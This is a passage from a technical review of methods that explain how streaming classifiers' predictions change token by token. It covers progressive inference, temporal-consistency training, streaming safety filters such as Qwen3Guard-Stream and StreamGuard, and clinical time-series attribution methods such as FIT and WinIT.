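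Small coalitions from masked copies always consist of a copy's earliest unmasked inputs, so late inputs rarely appear in them and the coalitions do not follow the Shapley distribution. Kariyappa and colleagues correct this through the choice of masks. They classify coalitions by size and by the position of the last input present, then use counting arguments to find the probability that a mask of one type yields a coalition of another. From these probabilities they compute the mask distribution whose coalitions come closest to the Shapley distribution. Where the match is imperfect, the regression weights each coalition by its desired frequency divided by its actual one. They also leave every input after a mask's last chosen one in place, because those positions supply further coalitions without extra computation.

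#### Repeating the procedure at every prefix

Kariyappa and colleagues explain a single prediction on a finished text, but their procedure could also fill the influence table. At step $t$, an operator would treat the prefix as the complete input, run the multi-pass version on it and write the $t$ fitted values into row $t$. Using $2t$ new copies at every step would take 250,500 passes for a 500-token reply, although the early passes would be short.

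Because the classifier is causal, a masked copy's prediction at position 3 stays the same when position 4 arrives, so it remains usable for every later row. A system could therefore save computation by keeping 40 masked copies running alongside the real sequence and extending each one at every step with either the new input or a mask. Each row would then need 40 additional model steps and a new regression. The Shapley frequencies depend on the number of inputs, so the system would have to recompute the regression weights for each row. The optimised mask distribution also assumes that the sequence length is known, which it is not in a live stream. A revision is the difference between two estimates, so sampling error could hide small revisions. Using the same copies for neighbouring rows should cancel part of that error, though this arrangement is untested.

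### Tests on seven text tasks

Kariyappa and colleagues compared both versions with older methods on seven classification tasks. IMDB and SST-2 contain film reviews, and AG-News contains news items on four topics. Three sets of tweets cover finance, sentiment and emotion. In TrueTeacher, the model predicts whether a statement agrees with a document. The classifiers were GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and, for AG-News and the finance tweets, Llama-2 with 7 billion. For each task, the team explained the score of the correct class on 500 random test examples. They scored sentences in IMDB and TrueTeacher and words in the other five.

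The activation test masks the whole text, then restores the inputs one at a time, starting with the highest attribution, while recording the probability of the correct class. The score is the area under the probability curve. A higher score is better because a good ranking raises the probability early. The inverse activation test restores the inputs with the lowest attributions first. Here a lower score is better because a good ranking begins with the inputs that count against the correct class.

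The team measured each method's added computation in extra model passes. The single-pass version adds almost no computation, and the same is true of last-layer attention, which uses the attention weights in the model's top layer as scores. Methods that send a signal backwards through the network need one pass. Two of these appear in the table of activation results below: GAE, which combines attention weights with gradients, and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) adapted to transformers. Kernel SHAP and the multi-pass version need $2n$ passes, or 40 for a review of 20 sentences.

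| Task | Random order | Best other method costing 0 or 1 pass | Single-pass (0) | Kernel SHAP ($2n$) | Multi-pass ($2n$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.855 | 0.916 (GAE) | 0.951 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| SST-2 | 0.756 | 0.863 (GAE) | 0.840 | 0.899 | 0.946 |
| AG-News | 0.763 | 0.855 (last-layer attention) | 0.817 | 0.778 | 0.867 |
| Finance tweets | 0.763 | 0.811 (LRP) | 0.814 | 0.821 | 0.847 |
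| Sentiment tweets | 0.583 | 0.687 (GAE) | 0.747 | 0.816 | 0.887 |
| Emotion tweets | 0.624 | 0.792 (GAE) | 0.869 | 0.871 | 0.929 |
| TrueTeacher | 0.699 | 0.835 (LRP) | 0.879 | 0.811 | 0.921 |

On IMDB, the single-pass version scored 0.951 and Kernel SHAP 0.959. Their 95% confidence intervals (±0.008 and ±0.009) overlap, so the $2n$ additional passes improved the score little, if at all. Even the random order scored 0.855 on this task, presumably because a few sentences from almost any part of a review reveal its verdict. Among methods that need at most one pass, the single-pass version scored best on five of the seven tasks in both tests, though its lead in the activation test on the finance tweets was only 0.003.

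The multi-pass version performed best on every task in both tests, but its lead was sometimes no larger than the uncertainty. On AG-News, it scored 0.867 against 0.855 for last-layer attention, with intervals of about ±0.02 for both. The paper's headline figure for the inverse test, a reduction of up to 57.5%, is too high. It refers to the emotion tweets, where Kernel SHAP scored 0.337 and the multi-pass version 0.214. The reduction is actually 36.5%; dividing the difference by the new score instead of the old one gives 57.5%.

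Most of the gain came from the additional coalitions and little from the optimised masks. Drawing masks directly from the Shapley distribution gave slightly worse results, by at most 0.016, on all seven tasks in the inverse test and on five in the activation test. This simpler scheme did better on AG-News and the finance tweets in the activation test.

Part of the advantage in the inverse test comes from having negative scores. Attention weights cannot be negative. For LRP and for gradients multiplied by inputs, the team used the size of the attribution without its sign, because this improved the older methods' results. So none of these methods can mark a word as evidence against a class, which the inverse test rewards. Kernel SHAP is the fairer comparison because its scores are signed. It beat the single-pass version on five of the seven tasks in the activation test and on four in the inverse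 test.

#### AG-News and the order of the inputs

On AG-News, last-layer attention beat the single-pass version by 0.855 to 0.817 in the activation test and by 0.620 to 0.692 in the inverse test, where lower is better. The confidence intervals overlap slightly in the activation test but not in the inverse test. Repetition is a plausible reason, since a sports report contains many words that indicate sport and prefix differences credit mainly the first few. But repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because Kernel SHAP did even worse, at 0.778, hardly better than a random order.

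The result does not make attention weights a safe substitute. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) studied how text generators use the documents given to them in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. A transformer has many units called heads, which each compute a set of attention weights in parallel. Averaging the weights over all heads gave good attributions for some models and poor ones for others. The team instead learned a coefficient for each head by removing random parts of the input and measuring the effect. The learned combination performed about as well as methods that run many removals for every new text, and took less than half the time of one forward pass. Learning the coefficients took the equivalent of about 64,000 passes, and an operator would have to do this once for each model.

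The credit an input receives can depend heavily on the order of the inputs. For TrueTeacher, Kariyappa and colleagues placed the statement before the document, so that the model would already have the statement when it processed each sentence. With the document first, the model would make all its predictions about the document without the statement, and the statement would then receive the credit for every agreement or contradiction. Researchers can reorder a finished text this way, but a streaming classifier has to process its inputs in the order they arrive.

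### Later comparisons and extensions

These models are old, since the paper appeared in 2024 and Llama-2 dates from 2023. The closest later comparison is in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, where Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested ten attribution methods on models as large as the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. In one test, they placed an irrelevant passage from a story before a passage with the answer to a science question and measured how much of the attribution fell on the second passage. Progressive inference came fourth on all four models, behind HETA and two other recent methods. It ranked lower on most of the measures that perturb the input. On one of these, with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, it came seventh, below integrated gradients.

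This is weak evidence about classifiers, because Pramanik and colleagues explained the next word of a generated text. A text generator predicts whichever word comes next at each position, so it has no class score that develops from one position to the next. HETA's reported values in their first test are also puzzling. They run from 4.25 to 5.10, but under the stated definition they could not exceed 1, because HETA's scores are never negative and the attributions for a text add up to one. The ranking may still hold, but the sizes of the differences are hard to interpret.

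*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the same subtraction to reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's replies during training. The chatbot normally receives one reward at the end of a reply. *RED* instead applies the scoring layer after every token and rewards each token with the change in the score, so the rewards add up to the final score minus the score for the prompt alone. In question answering, this improved results over the single final reward for all three chatbots tested, whereas an existing method that divides the reward according to attention weights did worse than the single final reward. The improvement does not show that each token received the right credit because, as Li and colleagues explain, dividing the reward in this way leaves the best possible behaviour unchanged, and even a poor division can speed up learning.

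### Truncated and masked sequences

Progressive inference treats the prediction at position $i$ as an approximation to the prediction on the full-length text with everything after position $i$ masked:

$$p_i \approx f(x_1, \dots, x_i, m, \dots, m),$$

where $m$ is the mask token. The two can differ because the model produces the right-hand side only after processing all the masks. Kariyappa and colleagues state that the error can vary with the position, the length of the text and the model. They list two reasons why the multi-pass scores differ from Shapley values: the coalitions from one copy are correlated, because each contains the one before, and the intermediate predictions may not match the predictions on the equivalent masked texts. They also assume that a masked text is a valid input at all, although a classifier trained on ordinary prose has rarely seen one full of dots. A later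 survey, *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), repeats the correlation and the mismatch as limitations of the method.

The team did not measure the error directly, which would only require comparing the two predictions at a sample of positions. Some indirect evidence suggests the error is tolerable. For most datasets, the multi-pass scores were very similar to those of Kernel SHAP with eight times its usual budget, and Kernel SHAP uses predictions on full-length masked texts. The activation test also feeds the model masked texts, and rankings computed from truncated texts did well in it.

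For a live stream, the single-pass version does not need this approximation. The later inputs do not exist yet, so $p_i$ is exactly the classifier's prediction on the prefix, and the prefix difference is exactly the change an operator saw on the screen. The multi-pass version still needs it because its regression treats two kinds of missing input as the same. In its coalitions, an input missing from the middle of a copy is replaced by a mask, while one missing from the end has nothing in its place.

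Even an exact prediction on a prefix can be meaningless if the classifier was trained only on complete sequences, because nothing in that training forced it to give sensible outputs earlier. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that reward models trained on pairs of complete replies can give a partial reply any score. Such a model could score every partial reply zero and produce the full score only at the last token. Crediting each token with the change in score would then give all the credit to the last token, which may be a full stop.

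The theorem describes what training permits rather than what trained networks usually do. The results on the seven text tasks suggest that prefix predictions are often informative even without separate training, perhaps because short complete texts resemble the beginnings of long ones. But the problem does occur in practice. Rashid and colleagues used reward models to choose the words of a summary one at a time. With the same rule for choosing words, the average reward was 1.57 using a reward model trained on complete summaries and 2.06 using one trained on prefixes as well. In a dialogue task, both kinds of model led to an average reward of −0.97.

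## Training a classifier so that its early predictions mean something

If a classifier trained only on complete sequences gives meaningless scores on short prefixes, the first rows of its influence table are meaningless too. Maystre and colleagues tested such early predictions by training OPT-125M, a small language model, to classify texts from the state at the last token, which they believe is the most common method. On medical abstracts with 23 topics, the classifier was right for 80.6% of complete texts. After four tokens it was right for 16.7%, barely better than the 16.0% from always guessing the most frequent topic. The same model trained only on four-token openings reached 24.5%, so those tokens contained information that the first classifier was not using.

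In a safety filter, this fault mainly causes false alarms. *From Judgment to Interference* describes a test in which the language model Qwen2.5-7B was trained to classify complete replies. It passed 93.3% of harmless replies when it saw them whole, but only 63.2% when it judged every prefix. Part of the drop comes from making hundreds of predictions per reply, each of which could be a false alarm. But a monitor of the same size, trained on labelled tokens, passed 97.7% while also judging every prefix.

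### Temporal consistency

Maystre and colleagues build their training method on the condition that a calibrated probability equals the average of its possible next values:

$$p(y \mid x_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(y \mid x_{1:t+1}) \,\big|\, x_{1:t}\,\big].$$

The average weights each thing that could arrive next by its probability. Suppose a patient's risk will be 0.9 if a laboratory result comes back high, which has probability 1/4, and 0.1 otherwise. The risk before the result must then be $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.3$. A classifier that outputs 0.2 at that point is wrong, because we could already correct it to 0.3 without waiting for the result.

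Being right on average at every length is not enough. For example, a classifier might correctly output 0.9 or 0.1 after the first word, then lose that information and output 0.5 after the second. If half of all texts are positive, its predictions match the true frequencies at both steps, but the change from the first prediction to the second is predictable.

The simplest way to train on prefixes is to compare every prediction with the final label:

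$$L_{\text{direct}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y \mid x_{1:t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $T$ for the length of the sequence. With unlimited data this also leads to the correct probabilities. With limited data, the final label is a noisy target for an early prefix, because it depends on much that has not yet arrived. Maystre and colleagues therefore borrow from temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement-learning technique that trains each prediction of an outcome on the prediction made one step later. They compute a target $z_t$ for every step, working backwards from the end:

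$$z_T = \delta_y, \qquad z_t = \lambda z_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{1:t+1}),$$

$$L_{\text{TC-}\lambda} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\big[z_t \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{1:t})\big].$$

Here $\delta_y$ puts probability 1 on the true class, and $H[z\,\|\,p] = -\sum_k z_k \log p_k$ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the prediction equals the target. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives direct training, apart from the division by $T$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ trains each prediction only on the next one. The last prediction is always trained on the true label, because otherwise a classifier that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy the condition. The training procedure holds the targets fixed during each update, so that earlier predictions move towards later ones and not the reverse. The procedure adds almost no computation, because a causal model produces all the predictions in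 one pass.

Maystre and colleagues prove that the gain can be large in a simplified case. A sequence passes through several layers of $W$ possible states, with every transition equally likely, and then ends in one of two classes. As the number of sequences grows, the expected squared error for a state in the first layer becomes $W$ times smaller with $\lambda = 0$ than with direct training. Sequences that start differently often reach the same state later, so the prediction for each start can also draw on how the others end. Two long texts almost never reach the same state, and the team accepts that the proof does not strictly apply to language models.

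### Accuracy after 4 and 16 tokens

They compared the training methods on four collections of texts: medical abstracts (Ohsumed), messages from 20 discussion groups (Newsgroups), film reviews (IMDB) and news items (AG-News). The table gives the percentage of OPT-125M's predictions that were correct after 4 tokens, 16 tokens and the whole text.

| Training | Ohsumed | Newsgroups | IMDB | AG-News |
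|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent class | 16.0 | 5.3 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Last token only | 16.7 / 45.0 / 80.6 | 6.5 / 9.4 / 87.9 | 56.6 / 68.4 / 94.7 | 54.4 / 78.3 / 94.8 |
| Direct, all prefixes | 30.5 / 65.5 / 81.1 | 27.7 / 40.1 / 89.0 | 63.5 / 74.7 / 94.4 | 80.0 / 92.6 / 94.8 |
| TC-λ, all prefixes | 33.7 / 68.3 / 81.8 | 33.4 / 44.7 / 88.5 | 64.7 / 75.7 / 94.9 | 81.4 / 93.0 / 95.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from training on prefixes. On Ohsumed after 16 tokens, direct training scores 20.5 points higher than the last-token method, and temporal consistency adds another 2.8. The gain from temporal consistency is largest on short prefixes. On whole texts it is below one point, and on Newsgroups it is negative. A separate model trained only on 16-token openings did even better on Newsgroups, at 47.3%, but a streaming classifier would need one such model for every length.

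On Ohsumed, a directly trained model had to be about ten times larger to match one trained with the new loss. Successive predictions also differed less with the new loss. This helps an explainer because there is less unexplained change in the predictions to distribute, but smoothness alone would not show that the remaining change is justified.

The second experiment used verifiers, which are classifiers that estimate whether a language model's solution to a problem will turn out correct. Maystre and colleagues used Qwen2.5-0.5B to generate 32 solutions to each of 7,473 school mathematics problems and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The problem alone therefore no longer predicted the label, which removed a shortcut like the one that misled the early filter of Lenin and colleagues. After eight tokens of a solution, the verifier trained with the new loss ranked a random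 correct solution above a random incorrect one almost 70% of the time. The team then started twice as many solutions as it needed, dropped the lower-scoring half after ten tokens and finished the rest. For the same accuracy, this took 23% to 33% fewer tokens than finishing every solution.

The first eight tokens of a solution rarely contain an arithmetic mistake, so a low score at that point predicts that the solution will go wrong. It doesn't mark the latest token as the error.

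### How far a calibrated prediction should move

If the predictions are true conditional probabilities, the expected prefix difference $d_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$ is zero at every step, whatever has arrived so far. This also limits the size of the changes. Given the prefix at step $t-1$,

$$\mathbb{E}[d_t^2] = \mathbb{E}[p_t^2] - 2p_{t-1}\mathbb{E}[p_t] + p_{t-1}^2 = \mathbb{E}[p_t^2] - p_{t-1}^2,$$

because $\mathbb{E}[p_t] = p_{t-1}$. Adding up the steps from a starting probability $p$ cancels everything except the two ends:

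$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t^2\Big] = \mathbb{E}[p_T^2] - p^2 \le p - p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The inequality holds because the square of a probability is never larger than the probability itself, and the average final prediction is $p$. The two sides are equal if the complete sequence settles the class with certainty. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) use this relationship in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* to test whether people, algorithms and markets revise their probability estimates rationally.

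For a filter that starts at 0.1, the squared changes should sum to at most 0.09 on average. A single jump from 0.1 to 0.9 contributes 0.64, so such jumps must be uncommon. By the first condition, if we stop each sequence when its prediction first reaches 0.9, or at its end, the average prediction at the stopping point is still 0.1. So at most $0.1/0.9$, or 11%, of sequences can reach 0.9. An operator can check this without labels. If 30% of replies that start at 0.1 reach 0.9, the filter is miscalibrated on this traffic, and some of the jumps that an attribution method explains are errors.

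Augenblick and Rabin found that more than 3,000 people forecasting political events revised their predictions roughly 20% more than their growing certainty justified. The case they studied that is closest to a streaming classifier is an algorithm that updates a baseball team's chance of winning after each play, and its estimates moved slightly too little.

Predictable drift is also a sign of miscalibration. If predictions near 0.3 at hour 10 average about 0.4 at hour 11, the classifier should have output 0.4 an hour earlier, and the average rise should not be attributed to the measurements at hour 11. But a steady rise in a single sequence does not show miscalibration, so drift must be measured over many sequences. In an example from Augenblick and Rabin, a politician wins an election only by avoiding a gaffe in each of three weeks, with an even chance each week. If no gaffe occurs, the correct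 probability of victory rises from 1/8 to 1/4, 1/2 and 1, because each week without a gaffe is evidence that the politician will win. The average change is still zero, because until a gaffe occurs, the probability is as likely to fall to 0 each week as to double.

These rules apply to probabilities, not log-odds. If a probability of 0.2 is equally likely to become 0.1 or 0.3, the log-odds falls on average from −1.39 to −1.52, even though the classifier is perfectly calibrated. An analyst who explains log-odds to keep revisions tied to content therefore has to check for drift in the probabilities.

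Temporal consistency also doesn't determine how to divide a change in the prediction among the inputs. With a complete attribution method and a fixed baseline prediction, the sum of the newest attribution and the revisions to earlier ones must average zero, but each can still be predictable. For example, a transformer that dilutes all its earlier inputs at every step can be temporally consistent if the newest input's attribution offsets those revisions on average.

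### Harm already present or harm expected

Everything so far assumes that the classifier predicts one fixed outcome, such as the verdict of a finished review, but a safety filter can predict something else. Its developers must decide how to label the harmless opening of a reply that later turns harmful, and their choice determines what a jump in the score means.

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming filter in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, is trained to recognise harm that is already present. To find where a harmful reply becomes unsafe, the Qwen Team cut it off after each token and had several language models continue it. A token qualified if a separate classifier classified at least 85% of the continuations as unsafe or controversial, and if a large language model, prompted to consider only the text so far, also labelled it unsafe. The second check is necessary because models may continue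 a harmless opening harmfully. The team labelled as safe every token before the first to pass both checks, and gave that token and everything after it the label of the whole reply.

StreamGuard, which Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) present in *Predict, Don't React*, learns to forecast. It also uses sampled continuations, but averages their scores instead of looking for a boundary:

$$\hat v_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} O\big(x,\; y_{1:t} \,\|\, \tilde y^{(m)}\big).$$

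Here $x$ is the user's request, $y_{1:t}$ is the reply so far, $\tilde y^{(m)}$ is the $m$-th sampled continuation, and $O$ is a judge that scores the completed reply between 0 and 1. The team drew four continuations from each of four models, so $M = 16$. The target for the complete reply is its actual label.

Kavumba and colleagues reject the simpler option of giving every prefix the final label, because it labels openings such as "I" or "The" unsafe whenever the reply ends badly. But a classifier trained on many replies learns the average of these labels, and "The" also begins many harmless replies. If the training replies resemble the sampled continuations, both methods train the classifier to predict the same probability, but sampling gives a less noisy target.

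Given the opening "To build a bomb, first you must", a filter like Qwen3Guard-Stream may still rate the text safe because it contains no instructions yet, whereas StreamGuard, which forecasts harm, should give it a high score if the likely continuations are harmful. When the first real instruction arrives, the score for present harm jumps, but the forecast hardly moves because the harm was already expected. An explanation by prefix differences would then highlight the instruction for the first filter and the harmless-looking opening for the second. Both explanations would be correct, but a moderator who must show a user the offending passage needs the first. *From Judgment to Interference* gives a subtler example, in which a reply condemns poaching and then offers a guide for people determined to do it, starting with the word "However", where a forecast could reasonably jump.

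The rules about drift apply only to the forecast. Harm that has appeared in a reply stays there, so a score for present harm should rise on average. A perfect present-harm filter would stay at 0 until the first harmful token and then jump to 1. The squared change in its score is 1, although $p(1-p)$ is 0 at the start. An operator who tested this filter for zero drift would wrongly conclude that it was broken.

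#### Detection results

Kavumba and colleagues compared the two filters on 813 unsafe replies in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence. An alarm counts as on time if it comes by the end of that sentence. The last column gives false alarms on harmless replies worded like unsafe ones. All figures are percentages. Qwen3Guard-Stream runs in strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe.

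| Filter (parameters) | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (0.6 billion) | 88.3 | 2.1 | 9.6 | 7.1 |
| StreamGuard (1 billion) | 92.9 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (4 billion) | 91.0 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| StreamGuard (3 billion) | 92.4 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8 billion) | 89.9 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| StreamGuard (8 billion) | 92.6 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

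StreamGuard missed fewer unsafe replies at every size, but the test is weak evidence of foresight. In 91% of the replies, the first sentence is already unsafe, and an alarm at the first token counts as on time, so a filter that judged only the request could do well. The Qwen Team used a stricter measure on its own test data, counting a hit only if the first flagged token lay inside the marked sentence. It reported a hit rate of nearly 86%. On replies that included the chatbot's written reasoning, the team's filter detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in 66.8% of cases.

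The two filters also differ in their underlying models and training data, so the table does not isolate the effect of the labels. Kavumba and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by varying StreamGuard's targets while keeping the same 8-billion-parameter model. When they replaced the average over continuations with the minimum, a prefix received a high target only if every sampled continuation was harmful, which comes closer to marking a boundary. Late alarms rose from 2.5% to 9.0% and missed replies from 4.9% to 8.6%, while false alarms fell slightly, from 4.5% to 4.1%. With the maximum, the filter caught 95.1% of the unsafe replies on time, but false alarms rose to 6.8%.

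On six standard collections of replies, the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard had an average F1 score of 81.9 and Qwen3Guard-Stream 80.4. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of harmful replies caught.) Lenin and colleagues report 83.6 for HaloGuard 2.0, which has only 0.8 billion parameters and also learns where harm begins. For 27,280 of its training replies, they generated a harmless opening and a harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harm began. However, they designed part of the training data around an earlier version's errors on these same six collections, which probably inflates the score. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a coarser approach that scores the reply sentence by sentence, so a jump in the score can be traced to a sentence but not to a token.

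A forecast also depends on which model is expected to write the rest of the reply. When Kavumba and colleagues took all the continuations from Llama-3-8B, the filter caught 93.8% of the unsafe replies on time, compared with 85.9% when they used Qwen2.5-7B. If an operator attaches such a filter to a chatbot that refuses harmful requests more often than the models used in training, scores will start too high and fall on average as the refusals appear. An attribution method would attribute that fall to the words of each refusal, although part of the fall only corrects a wrong assumption about the chatbot.

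## Scoring the newest measurement in patient monitoring

Kim and colleagues want patient monitors to explain the latest change in risk, because a 40% risk of sepsis could be a fall from 70% or a rise from 10%. Three methods explain this change by scoring the newest measurements. FIT measures how much a new measurement contributes to the shift in the prediction. WinIT also includes the measurement's effect on later predictions, and DeltaSHAP divides the change into positive and negative shares.

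### Alerts that follow a rise in risk

Many patients are in hospital because their risk is already high, so a monitor that sends an alert whenever risk passes a fixed level keeps sending alerts for the same people. In *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019) recommend alerts for a rise in risk instead, because staff may still be able to reverse it. In their experiment, an alert fired if a patient's predicted risk of dying in hospital had grown by at least half since the doctor's last round and had reached 20%. The hospital network in *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023) sends a red alert when the mortality risk, or its increase since the previous day, passes a threshold. Its staff also see a plot of Shapley values for each day's prediction. When an increase triggers the alert, such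 a plot explains the new risk level but not the increase.

For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive care clinicians wanted to see the change in the patient's state that had led to a prediction. All ten already knew about machine-learning tools for hospitals, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common this wish is.

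Hardt and colleagues explained rises in risk with integrated gradients, using a baseline in which nothing has changed since the doctor's last visit. If a patient's temperature was 100.1°F at 1 pm, 100.2°F at 2 pm and 100.9°F at 3 pm, and the doctor visited at 1:30, the baseline uses 100.1°F for both later readings. The baseline keeps the times of all measurements, so when a worried doctor orders a test, the method can attribute a rise in risk to the test's result but not to the fact that the test was done.

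An intensive-care doctor and two medical students rated explanations of 40 alerts. Each method had picked three results per alert. The raters accepted 57% of the results picked by this method as signs of deterioration, 40% of those picked by prefix differences and 24% of random picks. The 95% intervals for the first two overlap slightly. Because a separate model produced the alerts, the ratings show which explanations were medically convincing, but not which results influenced that model.

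### FIT and the shift in the prediction

Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) propose FIT, short for Feature Importance in Time, in *What went wrong and when?* The idea is to give the model the patient's history and one new measurement, then check how close its prediction comes to the one based on all the new measurements. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P_k \log \frac{P_k}{Q_k},$$

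which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are equal and grows as $Q$ departs from $P$. Write $x_t$ for all the measurements at hour $t$ and $x_{S,t}$ for those in a chosen group $S$, which may be a single reading. The score is

$$I(x_{S,t}) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x_{1:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid x_{1:t-1})\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x_{1:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid x_{1:t-1}, x_{S,t})\big).$$

The first term is the total shift from the previous prediction to the current one. The second is the part of that shift still unexplained when the only current-hour readings the model has are those in group $S$. If those readings alone reproduce the current prediction, the second term is zero and their score equals the whole shift. If they do not change the previous prediction, the two terms cancel and the score is zero.

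In an invented example, a patient's predicted sepsis risk rises from 0.10 to 0.40 in an hour when blood pressure falls and oxygen saturation improves. With only the new blood pressure reading, the model would output 0.50, and with only the new oxygen reading, 0.08. The total shift, calculated with natural logarithms, is 0.311. The blood pressure reading leaves 0.020 of this unexplained, so it scores 0.311 − 0.020 = 0.291. The oxygen reading leaves 0.387 unexplained, which is more than the total shift, so its score is negative, at −0.076.

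The minus sign here means that the reading on its own takes the prediction further from its new value, not that it reduces the risk. A blood pressure low enough to raise the risk to 0.80 on its own would score −0.071, almost the same as the oxygen reading, because it overshoots 0.40. And if the risk had fallen from 0.70 to 0.40, a reading that alone lowered it to 0.50 would score +0.172. Kim and colleagues therefore object that FIT gives the size of an effect but not its direction, which a doctor needs to know. The scores are also not complete, since those for blood pressure and oxygen add up to 0.215 rather than 0.311.

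To compute the second term, the model needs a value for every measurement outside $S$. Tonekaboni and colleagues train a generative model, a network that produces plausible readings from the patient's history, and average the predictions over several samples:

$$p(y \mid x_{1:t-1}, x_{S,t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\big[\,p(y \mid x_{1:t-1}, x_{S,t}, \hat{x})\,\big].$$

Here $\hat{x}$ stands for the generated readings. The generator also uses the readings in $S$, so when systolic pressure is low, it tends to produce a low diastolic pressure. In an example from *DynSHAP* (2026), a method for survival predictions, this kind of sampling gave more realistic patient histories than sampling that ignores correlations. However, a reading the classifier never uses can receive credit because it helps the generator predict one that the classifier does use.

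Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on artificial series where they knew which observation mattered. They scored each method's ranking of the observations by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. On the *State* data, where the decisive signal changes over time, FIT scored 0.171 and the next best method, integrated gradients, scored 0.041. On a simpler task, where a single spike determined the label, a form of occlusion scored higher than FIT, at 0.932 to 0.866.

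The tests of FIT also used MIMIC-III, which holds records from about 40,000 intensive-care patients in Boston. They measured AUC, which for a mortality model is the chance that it ranks a random patient who died above a random one who survived. Removing the 50 top-ranked observations per patient lowered the AUC by 0.133 with FIT's ranking and by 0.095 with ordinary occlusion's. This test used patients whose predicted risk had changed greatly, which suits a method built to explain changes. On a second task, predicting treatments such as ventilation, the AUC fell by 0.050 with FIT's ranking and by 0.072 with the best gradient method's.

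### WinIT and delayed effects

FIT scores a measurement only for the hour in which it arrives, so it can miss delayed effects. In *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) tested this on series they created in which a spike changes the correct label two steps later. FIT's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.803 without the delay and 0.002 with it. Their method, WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time), scored 0.996 with the delay.

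WinIT has to deal with the fact that successive readings of a vital sign carry much the same information. If a heart rate jumps to 130 at noon and stays there, deleting only the noon reading hardly affects the 1 pm prediction, because the model still has the 1 pm reading. WinIT therefore deletes a whole stretch. For one vital sign, let $i_a^b$ be the distance between two predictions at hour $b$, one from the full record and one without that vital sign from hour $a$ to hour $b$:

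$$i_a^b = \big\| p(y_b \mid x_{1:b}) - p(y_b \mid x_{1:b} \text{ without hours } a \text{ to } b) \big\|_1 .$$

The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over the classes. A generative model again supplies the missing values. The effect of the reading at hour $a$ on the prediction at hour $b$ is the difference between two deletions,

$$I(a,b) = i_a^b - i_{a+1}^b \quad (a < b), \qquad I(b,b) = i_b^b .$$

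Suppose that deleting the noon and 1 pm heart rates moves the 1 pm prediction by 0.30. Deleting only the 1 pm reading moves it by 0.05, because the generator still has the noon value and produces a value close to 130 again. The noon reading receives the difference, 0.25.

The final score averages these effects over a window of $N$ predictions:

$$\mathcal{I}(a) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{b=a}^{a+N-1} I(a,b).$$

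When a reading arrives, only the first of these predictions can be made. Leung and colleagues used $N = 10$ on hourly records, so the score for a reading taken at hour 30 includes the predictions from hours 30 to 39 and is not complete until hour 39. Their formula shortens the window when the record ends sooner, so in a live system the newest reading's score is initially based on one prediction and changes with each of the next nine. The team computed its scores on finished 48-hour records, so the delay was not a problem.

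An operator who needs an explanation at hour $b$ can skip the average and use the separate effects $I(a,b)$, which depend only on data up to that hour. For one vital sign, the intermediate terms cancel in the sum, as they do for prefix differences:

$$\sum_{a=b-N+1}^{b} I(a,b) = i_{b-N+1}^b .$$

The total is the effect of deleting the vital sign's last $N$ readings. These numbers form one row of an influence table, whereas WinIT's published score is an average down a column. The row still doesn't show whether the readings raised or lowered the risk, because $i_a^b$ is a distance and is the same in either case.

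On the MIMIC-III mortality task, removing the 50 top-ranked readings lowered the AUC by 0.099 with WinIT, 0.082 with Dynamask and 0.073 with FIT. This test removes a reading by overwriting it and every later reading of the same vital sign, which favours methods that pick early readings. Leung and colleagues repeated the test with two rules that stop overwriting once the readings have changed substantially, and WinIT still performed best under both.

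### DeltaSHAP and signed shares

To treat a measurement as missing, DeltaSHAP replaces it with the most recent earlier value (forward-filling) instead of using a generative model. Many monitoring systems already fill gaps this way, so the classifier receives the same input as it would if nobody had taken the measurement.

Let $\tilde{x}_t^S$ be the current hour with the new measurements in $S$ present and all others forward-filled. Kim and colleagues define the change to be explained as

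$$\Delta = f(x_{1:t}) - f(x_{1:t-1}, \tilde{x}_t^{\varnothing}),$$

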